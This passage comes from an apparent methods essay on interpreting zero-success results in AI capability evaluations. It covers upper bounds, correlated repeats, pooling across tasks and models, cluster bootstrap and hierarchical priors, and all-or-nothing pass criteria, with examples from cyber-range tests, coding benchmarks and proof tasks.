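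Nguyen does not credit the modifications with these seven tasks, writing that "never" is "a statement about our runs". A task that the agent solves one time in ten has a 43% chance of going unsolved in eight runs, so more runs of the unmodified agent might well have produced the same few successes.

The seven successes also indicate how low the success rates are. If the modified agents solved each of the 83 tasks 10% of the time, their eight runs should have solved about 47 of them. A rate of 1% on every task would give six or seven, but so would a mix of about 70 tasks that are impossible for these agents and a dozen that they solve fairly often. The counts can't distinguish the two cases.

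Even hundreds of failures can leave open whether a model has a low success rate or is unable to succeed. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a training method in which a model attempts mathematics problems, a program checks the answers, and the successful kinds of answer are made more likely. The method commonly uses eight attempts per problem. They calculate that a model with a 5% success rate on a problem will fail every attempt 66% of the time if it has eight attempts, 44% of the time if it has 16, and 19% of the time if it has 32. With 256 attempts, it would almost certainly solve the problem. They therefore warn against treating the problems with no successes in eight attempts as if the model could solve none of them.

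They then looked at the 265 problems, out of 976 from three benchmarks, that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. After two passes through the training material, it solved 70 of these at least once in a fresh set of 256 attempts, but 43 of the 70 had exactly one success. If training had changed nothing, a lone success among the 512 attempts would be equally likely to fall in either set, so finding it in the later set is very weak evidence of improvement. Five successes would all fall in the later set only 3% of the time, but just three problems had that many.

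Chen and colleagues sensibly conclude that many of the newly solved problems could be luck, while those with repeated successes support a real gain. But elsewhere they describe the 265 as "problems the base model cannot reach at all", which claims that the model is unable to solve them. Zero successes in 256 attempts are consistent with any success rate up to about 1.2%, and a problem with a success rate of 0.27% has an even chance of showing no success. Another 256 attempts by the untrained model at the same problems would show more directly how many of the 70 needed the training.

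### The Cooling Tower case

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, made by Anthropic, could not complete Cooling Tower.

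AISI added that the result did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range. In any task with many steps, attempts that fail before the step an evaluator cares about give no information about that step, however many attempts are made.

The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Together, the two reports seem to show a model gaining an ability in a few weeks.

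Checking this requires the number of attempts in April, which AISI did not give for Cooling Tower. Ten is a reasonable guess, since AISI made ten attempts at its other range, The Last Ones. That would make 20 attempts in all, with three completions. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split this uneven if the checkpoint made no difference. Three completions can be placed among 20 attempts in 1,140 ways. All three fall in the May set in 120 of these, and in the April set in another 120, which is equally uneven. The p-value is 240/1,140, or 0.21, so a split this uneven would occur about one time in five without any improvement.

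The same success rate could easily have produced both results. At a rate of 15%, ten attempts give no completions 20% of the time and three or more 18% of the time. If AISI made only five attempts in April, the p-value rises to 0.51. AISI would have needed 16 attempts without a completion for the p-value to fall below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

Completion counts on Cooling Tower alone therefore do not show whether the newer checkpoint was better or the same, since ten attempts per version would usually be too few to detect an improvement of this size. AISI described the newer checkpoint's cyber results as stronger but did not base this on Cooling Tower alone. On The Last Ones, completions rose from 3 of 10 to 6 of 10, though that difference by itself is no stronger evidence (p = 0.37).

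The May result shows that the newer checkpoint could succeed at Cooling Tower. A reader who had taken the zero successes in April as a lasting limit of Mythos Preview would have been proved wrong within weeks, whether the later success came from a better checkpoint or better luck.

### What an inability claim needs besides zeros

More attempts under the same configuration can only lower the upper bound on its success rate. A claim that a model can't do a task also has to hold under configurations that nobody has tried, so the evaluator has to look for a better one. This search, called elicitation, covers the prompt, tools, agent program and budget.

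The budget is often the easiest of these to change. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its suite of shorter cyber tasks, because without the limit the latest models succeed too often for it to compare them on its measure. It acknowledges that the limit understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and every attempt at the sixth once AISI removed it. On its cyber ranges, AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and expected Mythos Preview's performance to keep improving beyond that. April's result of zero successes on Cooling Tower therefore applies only to that budget.

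Whether a larger budget might help depends on how the failed attempts ended. In 93% of the unsolved runs by the small agent on Nguyen's workstation, the agent submitted a fix that the tests rejected, and the time limit stopped it in only 0.4%, so more time would have changed very little. A larger model in the same project ran into the time limit in about one run in eight on one set of tasks, so more time might have turned some of its failures into passes. In one task described by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a correct proof at its tenth step, but its 20 minutes had already run out, so the run counted as a failure. An evaluator who records only pass or fail would lose the information about how each run ended.

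Changing the agent program can matter as much as changing the model. Yang and colleagues ran o4-mini with a general coding agent and with one they had built for writing proofs. It succeeded on 17% of tasks with the general agent and 41% with the specialised one. It proved 250 tasks only with the specialised agent and 45 only with the general one. Each combination ran once per task, so some of those differences are due to chance, but chance alone would have produced about as many in each direction. An evaluator who had tested o4-mini only with the general agent would have recorded many zeros caused by the choice of agent.

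However, the specialised agent lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 81% to 67%, probably because it forced the model to work in small steps. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the best setup for one model will be the best for another. Help with the task itself can also turn failures into successes. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 17 proofs that human experts had left unfinished, but only six of the same 17 when it had to start from scratch.

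Elicitation can't prove that a model is unable to do a task, because no evaluator can try every prompt and tool. It can make a claim of inability harder to dismiss if the evaluator reports what they tried. Others can check and extend a claim like "None of these six configurations passed, with up to 100 million tokens each." If the evaluator writes only "The model cannot do this," others have to guess how hard anyone tried.

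Partial progress can suggest how far away a success might be. Before AISI first tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated attack with 32 steps, no model had completed it. Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps over ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and completed the whole attack three times. A model stuck at the first step would get the same 0/10 as Opus 4.6, but it would be much further from success. Zhang's 0/15 in Decay World also does not reflect partial progress, as well over half of the numerical predictions were correct.

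Progress of this kind weakens an inability claim but does not refute it. A model may complete 31 steps every time and still be unable to complete the last one. Conversely, a lack of progress is weak evidence of inability if the model fails at an early step and a small change to the prompt would fix the failure.

The strongest support for the claim that a model cannot succeed is a reason why success is impossible. In one *Bank-World* task, all 32 attempts by the four models failed the same check on how much money was available to pay suppliers. Rupawalla traced one failure and found that the model had read how much of a loan the customer had already drawn but left that amount out of its calculation. This explains the failure but doesn't show that success is impossible, because nothing prevents a model from including the amount next time.

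Another task in the same benchmark shows how failures with a shared cause can mislead an evaluator. Four models attempted the task eight times each, and in 31 of the 32 attempts the model replaced a review note and lost a statement it should have kept. The exception was one attempt by Gemini 4 Argon, which passed the whole task. An evaluator who had stopped after Gemini's first few failures could have mistaken a very common error for a fixed limit.

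A limit that rules out any success does establish inability. Nguyen measured how fast the larger model generated text on the competition's hardware, about 35 tokens per second. At that speed, it can produce at most about 17,000 tokens within an eight-minute limit. If a task requires 20,000 tokens of output, we know without running it that this configuration can't complete it. The claim covers only this configuration, because a longer time limit or faster hardware would allow more output.

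A logical argument can show that no model can succeed at a task. One of the unfinished proofs that Yang and colleagues gave to Sonnet 4.5 was for the statement that if you remove the first item of a list, the rest of the list does not contain that item. The proof checker rejected several attempts. The statement is false, as the list (1, 1) shows, so no model can prove it with any budget, as long as the checker is sound. Sonnet 4.5 eventually proposed adding the condition that the list has no duplicates, and human experts confirmed the correction. The failed attempts were a reason to examine the statement more closely, but only the counterexample shows that no model can prove it.

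### When a bound on the rate is enough

A practical user might object that nobody needs to distinguish a low success rate from an inability to succeed. For a firm that wants a model to reconcile its accounts, a success rate of 2% is as useless as a rate of zero. The firm only needs to know whether the rate is high enough to make the model worth using. A modest number of failures can show that it isn't, without a search for hidden abilities or an argument about what "cannot" means.

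This objection is right for most decisions, and evaluators could drop the word "cannot" from many reports without losing anything their readers need. But the success rate that matters depends on how many attempts someone will make and how bad a failure would be. A 5% success rate is useless for payments but may be quite useful for software proofs, because the proof checker finds the successes automatically. At that rate, the first success takes 20 attempts on average. A task cost $13.65 on average with Claude Opus 4.5 in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, so each proof would cost about $270, which may well be cheaper than an expert's time.

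Evaluators need many attempts to establish a low enough bound when a success would be dangerous and an attacker can easily try again. Suppose a developer wants to show, at 95% confidence, that somebody with k independent attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If the only evidence is a run of attempts with no successes, the evaluator needs about 58 times k attempts. An attacker with one attempt requires 59, which is feasible for many tasks. An attacker with 100 attempts requires about 5,840, and one with 1,000 requires about 58,400. No evaluator could make that many at the token budgets AISI uses for its cyber ranges.

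A bound also applies only to the configuration that was tested. This is a minor restriction for the firm, which can choose a configuration, have it tested, and keep it unchanged. A developer who releases a model to the public cannot control which prompts and tools people use, and someone may find a configuration with a much higher success rate that the developer's bound does not cover. Elicitation is then still necessary, even if nobody claims that the model is unable to do the task. If there is a reason why the task is impossible, establishing it would also take far less work than running tens of thousands of attempts.

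### Zeros without denominators

When a report gives a success rate of 0%, readers need the number of attempts to calculate an upper bound on the true rate. The bound is 45% for 0/5 and 0.3% for 0/1,000. Rounding can also hide successes that would refute a claim of inability. For example, two successes in 500 attempts is a rate of 0.4%, which rounds to 0%.

Publishing the number of passes and attempts takes a developer no extra work and lets readers work out the bound for themselves. Readers also need to know how the attempts were divided among tasks. A score of 0/100 could come from 100 attempts at one task or from five attempts at each of 20 tasks. The upper bound of 3% applies to a single task only in the first case, while in the second the bound for each task is still 45%.

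## Attempts that are not independent, and pooling across tasks and models

The upper bound of 45% after 0/5 assumes that the five attempts were independent. Suppose a server stores the model's first answer and returns the same text for the next four requests. The evaluator then has five copies of one failure, and the upper bound is 95%, the same as for a single attempt.

Evaluators often can't tell whether this happened, and even a small chance of it matters. Let c be the probability that the last four attempts merely copy the first, and assume that the five are otherwise independent. The chance that all five fail is then

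c(1 − p) + (1 − c)(1 − p)⁵

Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of 51% if c is 5%, 75% if c is 20%, and 90% if c is 50%.

Identical answers do not prove copying. A model asked the same simple sum five times will probably give the same answer each time, even if the attempts are independent. Independence depends on whether a later attempt could have turned out differently.

If the software is fully deterministic, repeating the same input on the same system always gives the same result. The success rate for that input is then either 0% or 100%, and one failure shows that it is 0%. This shows that the model cannot succeed on that exact input, but the claim is very narrow, because changing a word in the prompt or moving to another server may change the answer. For any wider claim, the five attempts still count as one.

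### What makes repeats alike

Temperature 0 is the most familiar cause of attempts that are not independent. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on a single consumer graphics card. In preliminary runs at temperature 0, repeats were nearly identical, and some models got stuck in loops of tool calls. The researchers excluded those runs and used the sampling settings recommended for each model family.

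Commercial services tend to vary more at the same setting because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) notes, a user does not control which batch a request is processed in. A private machine that handles one request at a time removes this source of variation, which may be why the repeats on the graphics card were so similar.

Numerical noise also has little effect when a model is confident. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how token probabilities changed across graphics cards and batch sizes. The changes were negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that is almost certain of a wrong step will therefore take it in nearly every repeat at temperature 0, even if the graphics card or batch size changes.

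Caching is harder to detect from outside. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the provider five separate requests for each programming problem, but all in the same job. They acknowledge that caching would break the independence they assume and that they did not monitor for it. Evaluators can at least keep the full text of every attempt and check for exact duplicates.

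A misleading prompt doesn't invalidate a claim about the configuration, because the prompt is part of the configuration. But if the claim is about the model under other wordings, five attempts with one prompt test only one wording. If an evaluator draws five prompts at random from a large collection and makes one attempt with each, five failures put an upper bound of 45% on the average success rate across the collection. If the evaluator draws one prompt and uses it five times, the bound is 95%, because that prompt may be unusually bad.

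Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on over 500 benchmark runs of 14 models, reports that agents often handled real infrastructure failures well but remained vulnerable to trivial rewordings of their instructions. It recommends running each task several times and also varying the prompt, the data format and the infrastructure.

Faults in the environment can also make attempts fail together. If a password expires one afternoon, every attempt made that afternoon may fail, even though the configuration would often pass on another day. Evaluators can reduce this risk by spreading attempts over several days and starting each one on a fresh machine.

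### Measured variation between runs

In published measurements, repeats at fixed settings usually differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* analyses 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A configuration's score changes by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run one picks. The standard deviation between runs was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0.

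Run-to-run variation differs a good deal between studies. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026), agents looked for the causes of faults in software systems. Three passes by the agent Codex scored 62%, 69% and 76% with a weaker model, Luna, while scores with a stronger model, Sol, varied by at most 4.5 points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 1.2 and 0.7 points over three full reruns of two models. Rescoring one fixed set of transcripts three times gave similar standard deviations, 0.95 and 0.79, so the model judge may account for much of that variation.

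These figures are all scores over many tasks, and such totals can be steady even when results on individual tasks vary a lot. If a configuration has a 50% success rate on each of 100 tasks, its total has a standard deviation of only 5 points. Scores on hard tasks vary even less. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), the standard deviation over three runs reached 6.5 points for the pass rate on easy tasks, but was 1.7 points for the share of feasible solutions on hard tasks, a share that was low in every run. Independent attempts with a success rate near zero would vary just as little, so a lack of variation is not evidence of copying.

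Results for each task are more informative. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 16 models attempted 99 programming problems five times each, and on average about 80% of problems ended in 0/5 or 5/5. The other 20% or so had mixed results, which would have been impossible if the five attempts were copies of one another. These mixed results support independence for the run as a whole, but they can't rule out a fault that affected one particular task.

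*Free to Look, Free to Reason* also infers inability from such counts. When the model had to answer in one shot, it failed 26% of cases in all three passes, compared with 14–16% for the two agents. The paper concludes that the model misses cases "outright rather than by chance". Yet a model with a 20% chance of solving a case on each attempt has a 51% chance of failing it three times. The counts are evidence that the agents solve more cases, but they do not show which of the remaining cases a system cannot solve.

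### Pooling three models in one world

In Zhang's Decay World, three models each failed all five of their trials. The combined result of 0/15 puts an upper bound of 18% on the average success rate of the three models, but not on the success rate of any single model.

The proof is short. For any two failure probabilities a and b,

ab = ((a + b)/2)² − ((a − b)/2)²

Replacing both numbers with their average therefore keeps the overall average the same and never lowers the product. Repeating this step can bring all fifteen failure probabilities as close as we like to their overall average, so their product can be at most that average raised to the fifteenth power. If the average success rate were above about 18%, the chance of 0/15 would be below 5%, whether or not the three models had equal rates.

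One model may still be well above that average. Suppose two of the models can never pass and the third passes 45% of the time. The average success rate is then 15%, and the chance of 0/15 is 0.55⁵, or about 5%. An evaluator choosing one of these models for a job should therefore use that model's own bound of 45%. The pooled bound is useful for questions such as whether Decay World is hard for leading models in general.

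If the models had made different numbers of attempts, the bound would apply to an average weighted by attempts. With ten attempts by one model and five by another, the first model's rate would count twice as much. Evaluators who want an unweighted average can get one by giving every model the same number of attempts.

Picking zeros out of a larger table also weakens the individual bounds. Zhang's study has nine combinations of model and world. If each of nine separate bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 37%. To have 95% confidence in all nine at once, the evaluator has to raise the upper bound for 0/5 from 45% to about 65%.

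### These tasks, or tasks like them

Pooling over tasks works the same way, as long as the claim concerns only the tasks in the evaluation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST AI 800-3, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of tasks, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential tasks similar to those in the set.

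Repeated failures on one task can support very different claims about a model's success rate on that task and its generalized accuracy, which is its average success rate across all tasks of that kind. Suppose a model always solves 60% of the tasks of some kind and never solves the other 40%. An evaluator who draws one task at random and makes five attempts has a 40% chance of seeing 0/5. The failures correctly suggest a low success rate on that task, but generalized accuracy is 60%. Making a hundred attempts at the task instead of five would not improve the estimate of generalized accuracy.

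Zhou and colleagues pooled each model's 495 runs (99 problems, five runs each), treated them as independent, and calculated an ordinary 95% interval. For the typical model, this interval was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems themselves. It was too wide for the original problems because the calculation treats differences in difficulty between problems as luck, even though those differences stay the same from run to run. A new set would contain different problems, and the interval was too narrow there because the calculation doesn't account for that change.

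Averaging the repeats of each task and calculating an interval from those averages accounts for the dependence between repeats when estimating generalized accuracy. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) did this for three runs on each of 146 biology problems. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, warns that the same method gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the fixed set of questions. It adds that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

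Zhang's wider question is whether a model can reason within a physics that contradicts its training, which is a question about generalized accuracy. For that question, all 15 trials in Decay World count as evidence from one world. Zhang also chose the three worlds to cover a range of difficulty, so they are not a random sample of possible worlds, and no formula can extend the results to other worlds.

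### How many attempts correlated attempts are worth

When tasks do resemble a random sample, evaluators can calculate how much information repeated attempts add. Let r be the correlation between two attempts at the same task, which is also the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. It ranges from 0, when all tasks are equally hard, to 1, when all attempts at the same task have the same result.

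Two sets of questions can have the same average score but different correlations between repeated attempts at the same question. In NIST's data, a group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables of data and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Repeated attempts at the same question gave more consistent results for the table questions than for the logic questions, and scores varied more from one table question to another. The correlation is therefore higher for the table questions, so repeating them adds less information about how the models would do on new ones.

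Suppose there are m attempts per task and each result has variance v. The variance of their sum is mv plus the covariances of all m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each equal to rv. The total is mv[1 + (m − 1)r], compared with mv for independent attempts. The factor

1 + (m − 1)r

is the design effect, which statisticians have long used to plan surveys. Dividing the number of attempts by the design effect gives the number of independent attempts that would be equally informative.

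With 15 tasks, five attempts each and r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 75 attempts count as 25. If all 75 fail, the upper bounds on generalized accuracy are roughly these:

| Correlation r | 75 attempts count as | Upper bound after 0/75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 3.9% |
| 0.25 | 37.5 | 7.7% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 11% |
| 0.74 | 19 | 15% |
| 1 | 15 | 18% |

More attempts per task cannot make up for having too few tasks. At r = 0.5, even an unlimited number of attempts at 15 tasks would count as only 30 independent attempts, and the upper bound would fall from 11% to 9.5%.

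These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, rather than the chance that every attempt fails. The exact bound depends on how success rates vary between tasks. At r = 0.5, it is about 8.5% if those rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for rates between 0 and 1. It is about 10% if most tasks are impossible and the model passes the others a little over half the time. The approximate bound of 11% is slightly cautious in both cases.

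The value of 0.74 in the table is the median Zhou and colleagues found for five attempts per programming problem; individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Workman and colleagues' interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a similar value of about 0.7. Correlations this high may be typical of benchmarks where most tasks are either clearly within a model's ability or clearly beyond it.

García-Carrasco and colleagues designed their study around this problem. They gave 16 configurations 15 data-engineering tasks, such as cleaning a public transport timetable or building a table of city statistics. Each configuration attempted every task five times under each of three conditions, for a total of 3,600 attempts. They calculated intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws 15 tasks at random from the 15, allowing duplicates, and includes all five repetitions of each drawn task. The spread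 of the resulting scores gives the interval.

They report that intervals over individual attempts are typically about 1.5 times narrower. Squaring 1.5 gives a design effect of about 2.25, so 75 attempts would count as about 33 independent ones. The gap can be larger for models in the middle of the range. One 4-billion-parameter model with access to tools passed 58 of 75 attempts. Its cluster bootstrap interval is 57% to 93%, while a Wilson interval over attempts would be about 67% to 85%.

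The researchers advise readers to treat their intervals as descriptions of this set of tasks, which is a reasonable warning against applying them to all data engineering. But they computed the intervals by resampling tasks, which measures uncertainty about similar tasks, so the intervals are wider than necessary for these 15 tasks alone.

### Why zeros defeat the cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap becomes unreliable as results approach 0% or 100%. García-Carrasco and colleagues' best configuration failed only one of 75 attempts, and its cluster bootstrap interval runs from 96% to 100%. Wilson's interval over attempts is wider, from about 93% to 99.8%, although the cluster bootstrap is supposed to be the more cautious method.

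When every attempt fails, the bootstrap interval has no width. The unquantised version of their smallest model passed none of its 75 attempts when it had to answer in one shot. Every resample of 15 tasks therefore contains only zeros, and the interval runs from 0% to 0% even with 10,000 resamples. The standard error vanishes for the same reason.

Even with some successes, the method needs a reasonable number of independent groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested it on subsets of 40 SWE-bench tasks. When the tasks came from eight software repositories, intervals from resampling repositories contained the true score 91% of the time. This fell to 82% with four repositories and 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because resampling a single repository produces no variation.

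Evaluators can't correct an all-zero result with the design effect alone, because they can't estimate r from that result. The estimate is the variation between tasks divided by the total variation between and within tasks. If every attempt fails, both are zero, so the estimate is 0/0, which is undefined. An all-zero result could come from tasks that are all impossible or from tasks with similar, low success rates.

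Qiu takes the correlation from earlier evaluations. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems predicted, with a median error within 3%, how much concentrating the tasks in two or more repositories would increase the spread of a typical new system's score. But the correlation varied between systems, and Qiu warns that it is specific to a particular pair of model and benchmark. A model that has never passed may differ considerably from the models used for the estimate.

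A simpler method avoids estimating r. For any task, the chance of failing all five attempts can't be higher than the chance of failing a single attempt. If an evaluator draws 15 tasks independently, the chance that all of them end in 0/5 is therefore at most (1 − p)¹⁵, where p is generalized accuracy. Counting each task once gives an upper bound of 18%, which holds whatever the correlation is. With five repeats, this is only slightly higher than the bounds of 13% to 17% that the range of correlations in Zhou and colleagues' data would give.

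The tasks may not be independent either. Qiu also drew sets of 100 arithmetic problems from 250 templates, each with 20 variants that used different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points when the problems in a set came from only ten templates, and 2.7 points when each problem had its own template. When tasks share templates, evaluators should count templates instead of tasks. García-Carrasco and colleagues' 15 tasks fall into five families and all come from one project. If the families are the independent units, 0/75 counts as 0/5, and the upper bound is 45% again.

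### What hierarchical models borrow

Counting each task once is safe but discards information that hierarchical models are designed to use. In such a model, each task has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution whose average and spread are estimated from all the tasks together. This moves the estimate for each task towards the common average, an effect called partial pooling. The estimate moves further when the task has few attempts or when the tasks seem similar.

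For a single task with no successes, the other tasks can matter more than the five failures. Suppose that other tasks have established the average success rate and the correlation r, and that success rates follow a beta distribution. After 0/5, the estimated success rate is the average of the other tasks multiplied by (1 − r)/(1 + 4r):

| Average on other tasks | Estimate after 0/5 if r = 0.1 | Estimate after 0/5 if r = 0.5 |
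|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32% | 8% |
| 10% | 6% | 2% |

If the tasks are much alike, five failures on one of them are probably bad luck, and the estimated success rate for that task stays fairly high. If the tasks differ greatly, the same failures suggest that this one is unusually hard.

Borrowing information makes sense only between comparable tasks and conditions. One of García-Carrasco and colleagues' tasks was to clean a table of cultural landmarks. Eleven configurations together passed none of 55 one-shot attempts, but 45 of 55 when they could inspect files and run code. A statistical model that left out this difference would pull the one-shot estimate up towards 82%. Analysts who know that the condition matters can prevent this by including it as a separate factor.

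In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) provide software for Bayesian versions of these models. They developed it at AISI, partly for expensive agent evaluations with fewer than 20 results. Their models use log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1. Luettgau and colleagues argue that partial pooling gives stable estimates from small amounts of data, where conventional tests are unreliable.

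If every task has only failures, however, that stability comes from the prior. Lower success rates always fit all-zero data better, so without a prior the estimated log-odds would go to minus infinity. Even a prior that looks harmless can therefore have a large effect. For a single task with 0/5 and a normal prior on the log-odds, centred on a success rate of 50%, the posterior probability that the success rate is below 1% is less than 1% if the prior's standard deviation is 1.5, but about 77% if it is 10.

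Like Jeffreys's prior, the wider prior favours success rates near 0% and 100%, so it is more informative than it looks. After five failures, only the weight near 0% remains. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of prior is up to the analyst. If reasonable priors give such different results when every attempt fails, the exact bound is a better headline figure.

Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which have the same structure of common and task-specific effects. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, the mixed models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than methods without a regression model. NIST notes that the extra precision requires additional assumptions, which analysts can partly check against the data. All-zero data contain no variation, so analysts can check very little against them.

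### More tasks or more repeats

For a claim about one particular task, an evaluator needs more attempts at that task. If a laboratory wants to know whether a model can carry out a specific attack, adding 50 other attacks to the evaluation will not tell it much. For a claim about tasks of some kind, new tasks are nearly always better per attempt. The table shows what an evaluator could conclude from 75 failures in 75 attempts, depending on how they were divided:

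| Tasks × attempts per task | Upper bound for any one task | Upper bound for similar tasks, whatever r is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 75 | 3.9% | 95% |
| 5 × 15 | 18% | 45% |
| 15 × 5 | 45% | 18% |
| 25 × 3 | 63% | 11% |
| 75 × 1 | 95% | 3.9% |

In every row, the average success rate on the exact tasks used has an upper bound of 3.9%.

This comparison assumes that a new task costs no more than another attempt. Zhou and colleagues take the cost of tasks into account. For a fixed budget, their formula for the best number of attempts per task is equivalent to

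√[(1 − r)/r × (cost of a new task / cost of an attempt)]

At r = 0.5, five attempts per task are best when a new task costs 25 times as much as an attempt. With the lower within-task variation in the paper's own data, that ratio rises to about 88. If the tasks already exist, as in a large public benchmark, it is usually better to run more tasks with fewer attempts at each.

Many more repeats can be worthwhile when tasks are built by hand. A trial in Zhang's study cost about a dollar in computing, while a new world needs its own observations, prediction scenarios and criteria. If a world costs 1,000 times as much as a trial and r is 0.5, the formula gives about 32 trials per world. Human time for settling disputed verdicts would raise the cost of a trial and lower that number.

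The exact number matters less than the formula suggests. In Zhou and colleagues' data, even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most. Zhou and colleagues recommend running a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the correlation, and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. A pilot with no successes can't provide that estimate, so the evaluator would have to use results from other models or count each task once.

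Someone deploying a model may still prefer repeated attempts at each task. Researchers at Princeton University contrast an agent that always fails the same tasks with one that fails different tasks in each run. Both can have the same average score, but a company can route the failing tasks to a person only if it knows which ones will fail. A single attempt at each task can't distinguish the two agents. The Princeton researchers used five runs per task, which can reveal inconsistent failures, but a task at 0/5 may still have a success rate of up to 45%. A company should run more attempts at such a task before assuming the agent will always fail it.

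## Zeros produced by the pass criterion or the scorer

Extra attempts are useful only if the evaluation would record a success. A model that gets most of a task right can still score zero if the pass criterion requires every part to succeed in the same attempt. The scorer can also reject a fully correct answer. The upper bounds so far don't account for either problem, because they are calculated from the recorded results.

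### How the parts of Decay World add up to zero

Under the composite criterion for Decay World in Zhang's study, the model's rules must meet six conditions, such as stating that every kind of system decays at the same rate, and avoid seven disqualifying patterns and more than 20 banned words. The rewritten rules must pass, and so must five predictions. Four of these are numbers, and the fifth is whether an ideal pendulum ever stops swinging.

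The models scored 0/15 overall but did much better on the individual parts. Seven trials passed on the rules, four on the rewritten rules, and three on both. Of the 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right (62%), and the other 23 had the right direction of change but the wrong size.

Suppose each of the four numerical predictions in a trial has a 61.7% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance of getting all four right is 0.617⁴, or about 14%. Three of the fifteen trials (20%) passed both earlier stages. If passing those stages is also independent of getting the predictions right, a trial has about a 3% chance of passing everything, and there is about a 64% chance that all fifteen trials fail. Zero passes was therefore the most likely result, even for models that got most of the numbers right. The calculation leaves out the pendulum question, which could only lower the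 chance of a pass.

The 14% depends on assuming independence. If some predictions are harder than others, the chance of four correct answers is lower. For example, three predictions with an 80% success rate and one with 7% have the same average, but the chance of getting all four right is about 3%. If successes cluster in the same trials, the chance is higher, and the 37 correct predictions could have filled nine complete trials.

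Only one trial passed every prediction, compared with about two expected from the 14% figure, so there is no sign of clustering. That trial, one of Gemini's, had failed on both the rules and the rewritten rules. The three trials that had passed both earlier stages all failed on the predictions. So no trial completed the full chain (0/15), although the models often got individual parts right.

The effect grows quickly with the number of parts. This table assumes that the parts are independent and equally hard:

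| Parts required | Pass rate if each part succeeds 80% of the time | Chance of 0/5 | Pass rate if each part succeeds 95% of the time | Chance of 0/5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.03% | 95% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 33% | 14% | 77% | 0.06% |
| 10 | 11% | 57% | 60% | 1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 94% | 36% | 11% |

Failing one part of a composite criterion can also produce a zero. In an earlier round of the F=mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right at every stage but in every trial failed the check on how it organised its rules. It would have scored zero under the composite criterion. Zhang then added a paragraph to the prompt asking for the smallest possible set of rules, with a note wherever one rule followed from another. GPT-5.5 passed two of five trials in the new round.

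The organisation check also affects comparisons between worlds. Zhang did not apply it in Decay World, and every trial in the Aristotelian world passed it. Without it, the score in the F=mv world rises from 6/15 to 9/15. The three worlds then score 9/15, 6/15 and 0/15, which matches the order of difficulty Zhang intended.

### The case for all-or-nothing criteria

Zhang defends the composite criterion on the grounds that the stages depend on each other. A correct rule is of little use as a theory if the model can't apply it, and correct predictions from incoherent rules do not amount to building a theory. The Gemini trial that passed every prediction after failing on its rules had the second problem, and a score based on predictions alone would have counted it as a success.

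Averages can also hide a failure on the one part that matters. All 60 numerical predictions in Decay World had the right direction. If Zhang had given half marks for direction, the models would have scored 81% on these predictions, although they applied the wrong relation more than a third of the time. The score would also have depended on how much credit direction received, whereas an all-or-nothing criterion doesn't need weights.

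Many real tasks are all-or-nothing. For example, a software fix fails if it solves the reported problem but breaks the login page. The composite pass rate is the right figure for a user who needs the whole task done, even if it seems harsh.

Evaluators can keep the all-or-nothing score as the headline and publish the counts for each part next to it, to show how close a model that scored zero came to passing. Zhang's study does this in its results, but its abstract gives only 0/15 and a description of the pattern of errors.

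### Apparent jumps in ability

Researchers have argued about harsh criteria before, in a debate over whether language models suddenly gain some abilities once they pass a certain size. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed that many of these apparent jumps came from the researchers' choice of metric. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their claim that the jumps "evaporate with different metrics or with better statistics".

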